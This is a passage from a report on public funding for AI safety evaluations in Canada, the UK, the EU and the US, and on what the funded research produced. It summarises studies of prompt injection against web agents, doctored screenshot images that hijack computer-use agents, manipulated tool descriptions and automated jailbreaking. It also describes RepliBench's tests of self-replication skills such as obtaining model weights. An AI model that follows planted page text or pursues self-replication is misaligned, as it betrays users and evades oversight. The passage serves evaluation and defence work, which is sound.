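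CIFAR asks for less reporting than Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants, which required quarterly updates. Winners submit one report after the first year and another within 45 days of the end of the grant. They also give a short online presentation and attend an annual meeting, with their travel paid.

For the 2026 Solution Networks call, two co-directors had to lead a team of up to six people, including at least one from Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). Members could come from government or industry, but CIFAR wouldn't pay them stipends. One stream covered the risks of synthetic content, such as faked images, and required most of the team to be based in Canada. Another covered AI safety in the Global South.

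CIFAR ruled out proposals that aimed mainly to advance knowledge and those that offered only a technical solution. A proposal for a benchmark alone could have been rejected on either ground. It would have had a better chance if it also included a tool for fixing the problems the benchmark found and a partner ready to use both.

The deadline for expressions of interest was 21 April 2026, and CIFAR planned to select up to three networks. It is unclear whether CIFAR has chosen them or when the next Catalyst call will open.

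### Evaluation projects in Canada

Few of the 24 projects are mainly about evaluation. Five clearly meet the rule used for the Alignment Project, because each is meant to produce a test or measuring tool that others could use. These five account for about C$1.2 million of the C$4 million if all their funding is counted as evaluation money.

Three of the five hold first-round Catalyst Grants. Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma and Randy Goebel are developing benchmarks and testing frameworks for models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Their work covers robotics, software coding and self-driving cars. A mistake in any of these can depend on what happens around the model. For example, a model might correctly identify a pedestrian but too late for the car to stop, a danger that a test using only a photo would miss.

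Gauthier Gidel is building an automated way to find weaknesses in language models, using methods borrowed from attacks on image recognition. Those attacks make small changes to a picture until the system mislabels it. Similarly, an attacker can reword a forbidden request until a language model answers it. If an automated attack succeeds with 30 of 100 requests on one model and 60 on another, the second is easier to attack by this method. A different attack might reverse the order, so a developer would need to test with several.

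Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang and Benjamin Fung are working on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things and supply information to search engines and chatbots. They plan to develop ways to evaluate how well these graphs withstand false information, and defences against it. For example, a tester could insert 100 false facts into a graph, ask questions that depend on them, and count the wrong answers.

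The largest evaluation project is a Solution Network led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri. It will create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*). Models trained on standard English often mistake Pidgin for offensive language, which can lead social media companies that use them to remove harmless posts.

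A simple version of the benchmark could use 1,000 harmless sentences, each written in both standard English and Pidgin. If a model flagged 20 of the English sentences as offensive and 120 of the Pidgin ones, that would suggest bias against Pidgin, unless poor translation had changed the meaning. A programmer in Toronto might not notice a poor translation, but a network of people in Nigeria will help the team check both the data and the models. The team also plans an open-source toolkit for auditing models and reducing the bias, which fits CIFAR's preference for solutions over research alone.

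In the fifth project, one of the four in the Alignment Project, Bei Jiang of Amii and the University of Alberta is trying to measure failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary tests. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of catching it. If all 10,000 go well, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A model with 100 million conversations a day could still give thousands of dangerous answers a day.

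Jiang plans to use standard statistical tools for rare events, which she considers underused in testing language models. One common tool is to test more where failures are likely. Suppose only 1% of conversations involve risky subjects, and the model fails in one in 10,000 of those and never fails elsewhere. A tester who runs 100,000 risky conversations should see about ten failures, and can multiply the observed failure rate by 1% to get the overall rate of one in a million. Finding ten failures in ordinary conversations would take about ten million runs. The tester must know which conversations are risky, however. If the model also fails on some innocent-looking questions, the estimate will be too low.

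Four more projects might count, depending on what their teams release. Alán Aspuru-Guzik wants to establish safety benchmarks for chemistry laboratories run by AI, but these may be standards for the laboratory more than tests of the AI. Sheila McIlraith's tools for managing AI agents include evaluation in specific settings. Yonatan Kahn will generate data from simulated physics to test how models learn, which could be a useful benchmark but may have little bearing on safety. In the second Catalyst round, Jesse Perla, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Serena Wang are designing a way to certify AI for professional roles, which will probably require tests.

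Two other second-round projects run experiments on people. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will compare how single and repeated chatbot conversations affect voters' attitudes, according to *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026). Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson will test whether a second AI system can protect people from biased information during public consultations. Both projects should produce evidence about AI's effects, and another researcher could repeat them with a newer model, but neither team has promised a reusable test.

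Jiang's project slightly raises the known share of evaluation work in the Alignment Project, from one project out of eight to two out of 11 when the three CIFAR awards omitted from the earlier table are included.

CIFAR also publicises two widely used benchmarks that should not count as results of these grants. *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (Brooks, 2025) describes MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and OSWorld, which tests computer use. Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Wenhu Chen and Victor Zhong helped create them, but both benchmarks came out before Canada had an AI Safety Institute. Chen has since joined the Pidgin project, so the programme draws on his experience.

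### More money for AI safety in Canada

The Canadian government promised its AI Safety Institute another C$50 million in June 2026, as part of a national AI strategy that McLauchlan covered in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the institute would expand its ability to conduct "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The money will also fund technical research and work on emerging risks, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*.

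The institute could spend this money on its own staff, on grants through CIFAR or on contracts. Only the grants and contracts would help outside evaluators, and the government hasn't made clear how it will divide the money.

In September 2026, Canada's federal government said it would invest C$150 million in LawZero, the non-profit that also won an Alignment Project grant, and Germany added €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The Canadian contribution is more than five times the budget of CIFAR's research programme. LawZero is using the Canadian money to build a new kind of AI model, so it isn't a fund evaluators can apply to.

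### What the European Commission wanted to buy

The European Commission needs tests more immediately than a research funder does, because it needs evidence about particular models to use its powers under the EU's AI Act well. Its AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models and investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to its model.

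The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Their expertise is particularly in cybersecurity, but the AI Act also covers risks such as biological weapons and the manipulation of people.

The Commission therefore held a tender for technical assistance, worth €9.08 million according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Digital Europe Programme funded it, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Commission divided the work into six separate contracts, called lots. Five cover types of risk, and the sixth covers the software and cloud systems needed to test AI agents.

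| Lot | Subject | Advertised value | Known contractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | Not confirmed |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Not confirmed | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Not confirmed | Technopolis Group and partners |
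| 6 | Software for testing agents | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The values of the first two lots come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post urging AI safety organisations to bid. The other four lots share the remaining €5.28 million, an average of €1.32 million each.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets out similar tasks for the contractors on the five risk lots. They start with workshops to identify how an AI system could cause harm and decide how much risk is too much. Suppose the concern is that AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Experts could list the stages of the work and identify where beginners usually fail. If beginners get stuck when an experiment goes wrong, the contractor could test whether a model helps them troubleshoot a harmless one. The workshop would also set a threshold,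 such as a doubling of the beginners' success rate, above which the Commission would treat the model as a serious concern.

Next, contractors build evaluation tools that are private to the Commission, and they fit existing public tests into the same framework. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template so that two people assessing the same model should get comparable results. They also regularly brief the Commission on new models, incidents and testing methods.

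The Commission can also ask for complex evaluations when it needs them. These include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave badly, and uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do something they otherwise couldn't.

Uplift studies are expensive because they need many participants. In a hypothetical study, 200 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory exercise, half with an AI model and half with only the internet. If 30 people in the AI group succeed and 20 in the other, the model seems to have raised the success rate by ten percentage points. But with groups this small, the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 2 points to a gain of about 22. A regulator would probably want a larger study before restricting the model.

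### Who won the EU contracts

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won Lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also names three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for building the tests.

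If the three-year contract is worth the advertised €1.8 million, it pays six organisations a total of €600,000 a year, or an average of €100,000 each. That is roughly the salary and other costs of one experienced researcher per organisation, and the group must also pay for computing, workshops and any large studies.

For sociotechnical risks, the Commission chose Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark as partners, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The team first met in January 2026 and will work until the end of 2028.

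AI safety organisations did not miss the opportunity in Lot 1, although the forum post had warned that they were missing opportunities like this one. The tender as a whole is harder to judge, because the winners of half the lots are unconfirmed and the lead contractor for harmful manipulation is unclear.

None of the contractors seems to have published an evaluation from this work yet. They are less than a year into three-year contracts, and the Commission will keep the new tools private. Outsiders may first learn about a test when the Commission uses it to justify action against a company.

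### How the tender differs from a grant

A researcher with a CIFAR grant mostly chooses the question and can follow up a surprising result. The EU contractors have less freedom. If a new model appears in 2027 and the Commission wants it tested quickly, the contractor may have to put other work aside. A grant recipient could reasonably decline such a request because the model wasn't in the project plan.

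This is useful for a regulator, which is buying a service as well as a set of tests. By the time a benchmark from a one-year grant needs updating, the researchers may have moved on to other work, but the EU contractors should still be available in 2028 to revise their tests.

But the contract is also harder to price, because a group has to guess before bidding how many requests the Commission will make and how difficult they will be. If the group allows for two small red-teaming exercises a year and the Commission wants five large ones, somebody has to cover the extra cost or the group has to refuse the work. Bidders should check whether the contract limits the work the Commission can request.

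CIFAR wants the Pidgin benchmarks to be open so that developers and policymakers can use them, while the Commission wants its new tests to stay private. Keeping the tests private reduces the risk of leaks, as it does for AISI's private collection, and makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass them without making the model safer.

The disadvantage is that other researchers can't check the tests for mistakes. This matters more for a regulator than for a research institute, because a bad test could contribute to a company losing access to a market. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing its methods and a few sample questions, or by letting independent experts inspect the rest in confidence. It could start by publishing the standard procedure that the contractors are writing.

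Small organisations face different barriers in each scheme. A lone researcher applying to the second Catalyst round needed a faculty post and a seven-page proposal. The EU tender required enough staff to run workshops, build tests and answer requests for three years, so the realistic option for a small applicant was to join a larger bid, as Equistamp did by providing engineering for Lot 1. A small testing company could prepare for the next tender by getting to know likely lead bidders before it opens, since applicants have only weeks to find partners after launch.

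The EU tender directs far more money towards evaluation. Its contracts are worth €9.08 million, while the five clear evaluation projects in Canada received about C$1.2 million (roughly €700,000). Part of the EU money pays for workshops, briefings and procedures, but nearly all of this work supports the assessment of AI models. A government that mainly wants tests will probably get more of them from a tender, but it may learn less about risks that nobody thought to include in the contract.

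### The United States and other countries

The United States has also bought safety evaluations under contract. SecureBio (2026) describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US counterpart to Britain's AISI. SecureBio can probably use some of the same expertise for both contracts, but it may not be allowed to reuse the tests. If both governments depend on the same few specialists, their evaluations may miss the same risks.

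It is unclear whether American researchers can currently apply for a grant specifically to build AI safety evaluations. In early December 2026, there was no confirmed open call for this work at the three obvious funders: the National Science Foundation, which funds university research; the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center; and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Applicants would need to check whether a call pays for tests of AI systems, because "trustworthy AI" can also cover new training methods, mathematical theory and education.

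India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia also have no confirmed open call, though Australia helps fund the Alignment Project. Applicants in these countries should distinguish a government institute that tests models itself from one that pays others to do so. An invitation to join a testing exercise may offer access to models or publicity without covering anyone's salary.

### The schemes compared

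The table includes AISI's four schemes for comparison. CIFAR's four awards through the Alignment Project also count toward that project's total. The evaluation shares are based on the number of projects, not the amount of money, and the lower figures include only clear cases.

| Funder and scheme | Instrument | Who may apply | Award size | Number funded | Share for evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
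| AISI: evaluation bounty | Bounty | Individuals and organisations | £3,000–£15,000 per successful task, more for exceptional work | Unknown | All, including agent scaffolds |
| AISI: Systemic AI Safety Grants | Grant | Eligible UK-based leads, with partners abroad | Up to £200,000 | 20 | About 5 of 20 |
| AISI: Challenge Fund | Grant | Universities and non-profits in any country | £50,000–£200,000 | Unknown | Unknown |
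| AISI and partners: Alignment Project | Grant or private investment | Universities, non-profits, companies and independent teams in any country | £50,000–£1 million | Over 60 | 2 of the 11 classified |
| CIFAR: first Catalyst round | Grant | Rules not confirmed; all winners had Canadian university posts | C$100,000 for one year | 10 | 3–5 of 10 |
| CIFAR: second Catalyst round | Grant | Canadian university faculty, led by a social scientist or humanities scholar | Up to C$140,000 over two years | 8 | 0–1 of 8 |
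| CIFAR: Solution Networks | Grant | Mixed teams of up to six with a member from a national AI institute (2026 rules) | C$700,000 over two years (2025 awards) | 2 | 1 of 2 |
| CIFAR: Alignment Project awards | Grant | Canadian applicants to the Alignment Project | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second | 4 | 1–2 of 4 |
| European Commission: technical assistance for AI safety | Tender | Organisations bidding alone or in groups | €1.8 million and €2 million for the two lots with known values | 6 lots advertised; 2 lead contractors confirmed | Nearly all, including related risk assessment |
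| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: biological threat evaluations | Contract | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 1 known | All |

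## What the funded work produced

The Systemic AI Safety Grants have the clearest published results of any of these schemes. In four papers, researchers credit the University of Oxford's grant for work on AI agents. Two of those papers introduce benchmarks. Anyone can download and run one, but the release of the other is unconfirmed. No published test has a confirmed link to the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) bounty.

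### How to trace a grant to its results

Tracing what a grant produced starts with the award record. For the systemic grants, the AI Security Institute lists each project's title, leads and organisations. A reader can then look for papers by the project leads and check the acknowledgements, where researchers usually name their funders. If a paper describes a test, the reader can look for released code and data, and then for outsiders who have run the test. A citation is weaker evidence of use, because researchers often cite benchmarks they haven't tried.

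A result should count as the product of a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funding scheme only if its authors credit that scheme. Thanking AISI in general isn't enough, because AISI works with outsiders in many other ways. For example, before any of its four schemes opened, it funded the research group Epoch AI to ask AI researchers about the automation of their work and how to test for it. It later partnered with the company Gray Swan AI on a public competition in which 2,000 participants got AI agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, according to AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025).

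Even a proper credit can be hard to find, because the name of the grant varies. The Oxford researchers variously thank the "UK AISI Fast Grant", the "UK AISI systemic safety grant" and the "2025 UK AISI Systemic Safety Grant". These are probably all the same award. AISI used "Fast Grants" in an early name for the scheme, and one of the papers that credits a "Fast Grant" thanks AISI on behalf of exactly the three people on the award record: Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi. A search for "systemic safety grant" alone would have missed two of the four papers.

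This method undercounts what the funded work produced. AISI announced the winners on 3 April 2025 and gave them 12 months, so a team that wrote up its results at the end may still be waiting for a journal to accept them. Training for union workers or advice to a hospital may never become a paper. Some researchers also forget to name a funder.

Counting the papers that acknowledge a grant can overstate its importance, because acknowledgements rarely show what each funder paid for. A £200,000 grant might have paid for most of one paper and only a few days of one author's time on another.

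### Oxford's four papers

Oxford's project was about the safety of AI agents that operate computers. The earliest paper to credit the grant, *MIP against Agent* by Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), is about doctored images that can take control of such agents. Two more papers introduce benchmarks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, by Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), tests whether text on a web page can divert an agent from its task. *BiasBusters*, by Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), examines favouritism in an agent's choice of online services. The fourth paper, *Measuring what Matters* by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), reviews 445 existing benchmarks.

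| Paper | Who credits the grant | What others can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aichberger and colleagues | The research team | Findings about an attack, and ideas for defences |
| Korgul and colleagues | Bibi, Torr and Mahdi | A benchmark, if the team has released the code as promised |
| Blankenstein and colleagues | Bibi and Torr | A public benchmark with code |
| Bean and colleagues | Bibi | A checklist for people who design benchmarks |

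Bibi also hoped to move towards certifying agents as safe. None of the four papers offers a way to do that, though a later one might.

### TRAP: diverting an agent with text on a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a dinner in an online calendar. An attacker has filled the event's location field with a fake notice telling the reader to click a link and accept new terms. A safe agent ignores the notice and answers the user's question.

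Korgul and colleagues built 630 cases like this one by pairing each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 deceptive messages. To avoid harming real users, they ran the agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, and adapted three tasks for each site. Each message combines one of seven ways of persuading people, such as an appeal to authority, with one of five known ways of manipulating language models.

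TRAP counts an attack as successful if the agent clicks the planted button or link. This makes scoring automatic and avoids an ambiguity in tests that require completing a long harmful task, where an agent that stops halfway may have refused to continue or may have been incompetent. But the score doesn't reflect what happens after the click, so an agent that types a password into the attacker's page gets the same score as one that notices its mistake and goes back.

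| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Across the six models, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. Llama 4 Maverick seems to have resisted them well, but it completed only four of the 18 ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it never reached the planted text. Comparing the models only on runs in which the agent had read that text would be fairer.

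In 639 runs, the agent came across the planted text and then used all 35 of its allowed steps. Korgul and colleagues think these agents were stuck in loops. The attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of disruption, although it would matter to anyone who needed the task done.

Korgul and colleagues give margins of error of about three to four percentage points, which are probably too small. They would be right if the 630 cases were independent, but the cases reuse the same 18 tasks and 35 messages, so a model's score on a website other than the six tested could differ by much more. Chance variation between runs is less of a concern. The team ran the full benchmark only once, but when it ran a sample of 120 cases three times, the success rates differed by less than 3%.

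The researchers could also change one feature of an attack at a time, which makes TRAP more informative than a single score. On the email site, they gave three models the same 35 messages, first with a button and then with a link. The button versions succeeded 46% to 66% of the time and the link versions 6% to 9%. A developer could use this result to decide which clicks an agent should confirm with its user.

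Rewording the messages to mention the user's task also raised the attacker's success rate, from 3% to 19% on a calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food delivery task. Korgul and colleagues warn that the sample is small. They also call these the two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with starting rates so far below the 25% average.

Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the strongest model, also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. A tester with little money could therefore start with the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5.

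The newest of the six models came out in August 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to the agents people use now. The benchmark would stay useful longer if other researchers could run it on new models. Korgul and colleagues promised to publish the full framework and code after a conference accepted the paper. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for 2026, but it is unclear whether the code is out.

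### BiasBusters: choosing between equivalent services

AI agents often have to choose between online services that do the same job. If five companies offer weather forecasts and agents nearly always pick the same one, the other four lose business, and users may get a slow or unreliable service.

Blankenstein and colleagues put together ten groups of five services for jobs such as forecasting weather and identifying languages. For each group, they generated 100 requests that all five services could answer. They gave each request to a model five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once. A full run therefore produces 5,000 choices per model.

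An unbiased model would choose each service 20% of the time. To measure how far a model departs from this, the researchers add up the differences between each service's actual share and its fair share, then halve the total. For *K* services with shares *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, the bias score is:

½ × (|*P*₁ − 1/*K*| + … + |*P*ₖ − 1/*K*|)

If a model picks one of five services 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, the first is 40 points above an equal share of 20% and the others are each 10 points below it. The score is half the sum of these differences, or 0.4, which means that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The worst possible score with five services is 0.8.

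The researchers calculate a second score in the same way for list position, because models also tend to favour services listed early.

| Model | Bias towards particular services | Bias towards list positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
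| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

All seven models were clearly biased. A developer can deal with position bias by shuffling the list before each choice, but a preference for particular services is harder to remove. Several models also favoured the same services, so a neglected company might not gain much if developers switched to another model.

The strongest predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the user's request. Still, a simple statistical model using this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services in a group also shifted models' choices considerably.

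Training data can create a preference too. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model on text full of references to one language-identification service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below its fair share of 20%.

As a remedy, the researchers had a second model list the services that could handle a request, then picked one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable service, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini spread its choices much more evenly.

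One weather service still got less than its share, perhaps because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using it. A model has good reason to avoid a service that is harder to use or less reliable than the others, but the bias score would count this as favouritism. Picking at random could also give users a worse service. The benchmark is most convincing when the services are interchangeable, and someone would have to test them to establish that.

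Blankenstein and colleagues have published the benchmark and code, so other researchers can use them to test newer models. The whole study took about 500,000 model runs, but a single pass on one model takes only 5,000.

Some of the same researchers reused the benchmark's task design in *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of deliberate manipulation. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a service's name and description to attract more agents. On average, this raised the service's share of choices from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model. Adding a fixed piece of boastful text to the description worked better on five of the six models. *ToolTweak* isn't a confirmed result of the grant, but it connects the bias research more clearly to security, because a dishonest seller could exploit the same weakness.

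### An attack that agents can see and people can't

Some AI agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and deciding what to click. Aichberger and colleagues altered part of an image so slightly that a person would be unlikely to notice, but the changes could make such an agent carry out a harmful command. They tested altered images on the desktop background and in a social media post.

The researchers developed the attack on 12 ordinary tasks in a Microsoft test environment for Windows agents and evaluated it on 12 others. The images usually worked on unfamiliar tasks and screens, but they were less reliable when the agent used different software to read the screen, and they failed on a model the researchers hadn't designed them for. An attacker would therefore need to know roughly which model the victim uses and have access to it or a copy.

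The grant probably had little to do with the original idea. Aichberger and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2025, before AISI announced the winners and only weeks after the planned start of the grants. The money may have paid for later experiments and revisions.

The study provides evidence of a danger, but not a benchmark for comparing agents. It suggests some defences, such as a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. Since the checker is never shown the screen, a doctored image can't fool it directly.

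Bibi and Torr have since won a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for research on making such attacks work across different models, which the first attack failed to do. The grant runs until June 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*. There is no sign of a second phase of AISI's own scheme.

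### A checklist for better benchmarks

Bean and colleagues asked whether benchmarks measure what their authors say they measure, a property called construct validity. For example, a reasoning test has low construct validity if models can pass it by remembering the answers.

The researchers began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and used keywords to cut them to 2,189. A language model then removed the clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these, chose 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each.

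Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. About 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Some of these figures depend on difficult judgements. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is only moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences.

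Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations for designers, which include defining what they are measuring, testing for unrelated skills that could affect the score, keeping some questions private, and looking at why models fail. A bounty applicant could use the checklist alongside AISI's standard, which covers some of the same points.

It is unclear how much of this review the grant paid for. Bibi is the only one of its many authors who credits the grant. The others credit a long list of scholarships, research councils and companies. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also worked on the review, including Christopher Summerfield, the research director who was to lead the grants programme. AISI staff presented the review as a collaboration and did not mention the grant.

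### Use by other researchers

Other researchers have cited at least three of the four papers. *WARD* (2026), on defending web agents, cites the study of doctored images. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), on ordinary instructions that lead agents to do harm, cites TRAP. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, cites the review.

The third study comes closest to showing real influence. Its researchers examine whether a benchmark's scores agree with those of similar tests and differ from those of unrelated ones. Bean and colleagues recommend such comparisons in their review, but psychologists have used them since the 1950s, so the newer study could easily have happened without the review.

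No outside team is confirmed to have run TRAP or BiasBusters on its own models. There is also no public sign that AISI has added either benchmark to its tests, though it could have done so privately.

### The other systemic safety projects

The search for credited papers covered only Oxford's agent project in depth, so it can't show whether the other 19 winners produced anything. The table below lists five of those winners that a reader might check next. The last column is a guess based on each project's title and aims.

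| Organisation | Project | Likely kind of result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| King's College London | Cooperation within groups of AI agents | A test for groups of agents |
| University of Edinburgh | How AI agents behave when they play games | Games in which researchers can compare models |
| University of Southampton and partners | PRIV-LOC | A test of models' ability to locate photos |
| Newtons Tree | CLIO: Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight | Hospital error rates or guidance for doctors |
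| The Alan Turing Institute | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | A policy report |

PRIV-LOC's three leads co-wrote a 2025 photo-location study, which is the strongest candidate for a result of the funding. Its subject and date fit the grant, but there is no confirmation that it credits the scheme, so it doesn't yet count as a result under the rule used for Oxford.

The King's and Edinburgh projects should be fairly easy to check, because academic computer scientists usually post their papers online. The other two may be harder, because a policy report might name its funder on an inside page that academic search engines don't cover, and a company that tests a language model in a hospital may need the hospital's permission to publish.

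AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 has no title about the results of the systemic grants, although the 12-month grant period had ended by then. Every winner had to write a final report, so a freedom of information request for all 20 reports might reveal more than a search for papers.

### Whether the bounty's tests are in RepliBench or Inspect Evals

RepliBench is the public benchmark most likely to include tests from the bounty. AISI built it to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, such as acquiring resources and obtaining its own model weights (the files that make up the model). Self-replication was one of the bounty's main topics, and AISI introduced RepliBench in spring 2025, soon after the bounty's final deadline of 15 March.

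AISI had asked for most of the bounty work by mid-February, which left a short time to include some of it in RepliBench. But RepliBench was a large project with its own research paper, and AISI had probably designed most of it before the winners finished.

UK AI Security Institute (AISI) staff describe RepliBench as their own work, with 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks, and don't mention the bounty. AISI had given a figure of 50 tasks in its May 2025 research agenda. The extra 15 could include tasks from outsiders, or AISI may have counted differently. The contributor credits in the RepliBench paper might show which. Without a credit there or a statement from AISI, the overlap in subject and timing isn't enough to count RepliBench as a result of the bounty.

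The bounty tests are less likely to be in Inspect Evals, the public collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI announced the collection on 13 November 2024 with dozens of evaluations, eight days after launching the bounty. Applicants were still writing their designs, so the first tests in the collection almost certainly came from elsewhere. AISI might have added bounty tests later, but it told builders that accepted tests would go into its private collection.

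Because the tests are private, the bounty's results are much harder to trace than a grant's. AISI could be running a winning test on every new model it examines without the test appearing in any paper. It could publish how many tests it bought, what they cover, and the names of builders who agreed to be identified, all without revealing the questions. None of the titles on its list of posts mentions any of this.

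### Results from the newer schemes and from abroad

No results from the Challenge Fund are confirmed. There is no public list of winners, so results can only be traced through papers that name the fund.

The Alignment Project is too recent to judge by its publications. AISI announced the winners on 19 February 2026 and the default project length is one year, so most teams are still working unless they started well before the announcement. The Tübingen team has promised to open-source its benchmarks for models that notice when they are being tested, so that output will be easy to identify.

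Outside the UK, the clearest evidence of tests in progress comes from the European Commission's tender. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, FAR.AI is developing evaluations of manipulation by AI for the group that works with the EU's AI Office on this risk. Apart Research, another AI safety organisation, received $200,000 to run manipulation evaluations for the AI Office over six months, before the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

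Philanthropists paid for both pieces of work. The public contract may not have covered everything the AI Office needed, or the donors may have wanted to add to it or speed it up. Either way, private money will have helped produce any resulting tests. Those tests may also be hard to trace, because the Commission plans to keep its contractors' tools private.

Canada's first one-year grants date from 2025, so some of those teams should have finished. No published benchmark is confirmed to credit the Canadian programme, but as with most of the British projects, a paper-by-paper search might find one.

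## How to judge whether the schemes bring in new evaluators

A paper that credits a grant shows that somebody did the work, but not that the grant brought anyone new into AI evaluation. To judge that, a reader needs to know whether the winners had built safety tests before, whether they would have done the work without the money, and how much of the money paid for tests. It also matters whether anyone uses the tests, and whether they were ready before AI models became too capable for them.

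### Who counts as new

Under a strict definition, a new evaluator is someone who had never built an AI safety test, built one because of the scheme, and later built another. The last condition excludes people who contribute one test and then leave the field.

No funder seems to publish figures on how many new evaluators its scheme brings in, but outsiders could collect some. Thirteen people lead the five Systemic AI Safety Grants projects that mainly test AI systems, and a reader could check their earlier publications in an afternoon. That check would still miss many newcomers, because a professor with a long record may use the grant to hire a researcher who has never written a test.

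The Alignment Project attracted people from outside AI safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields. Two of the winners, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, will study what happens when designers choose what an AI system remembers and forgets. This may be their first work on alignment, but it is theoretical, so it won't necessarily make them evaluators.

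AISI's bounty was the easiest scheme for a newcomer to enter, because individuals could apply with only a design. It prompted at least one beginner to learn AISI's software. That beginner recalls in a blog post, *Getting started with model evaluations*, choosing agent evaluations over scaffolds because they seemed slightly more achievable in the time left. Another 49 people attended Arcadia Impact's design day in London, where the prize pool was about £69 per person. That would be very cheap if even two or three of them still build tests, but nobody seems to have published a follow-up.

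### The odds of winning

AISI's two schemes with known results together rejected more than 1,000 applications. The table compares them with the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists pay for, and Palisade Research's Misalignment Bounty.

| Scheme | Applications | Winners | Success rate | Average award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
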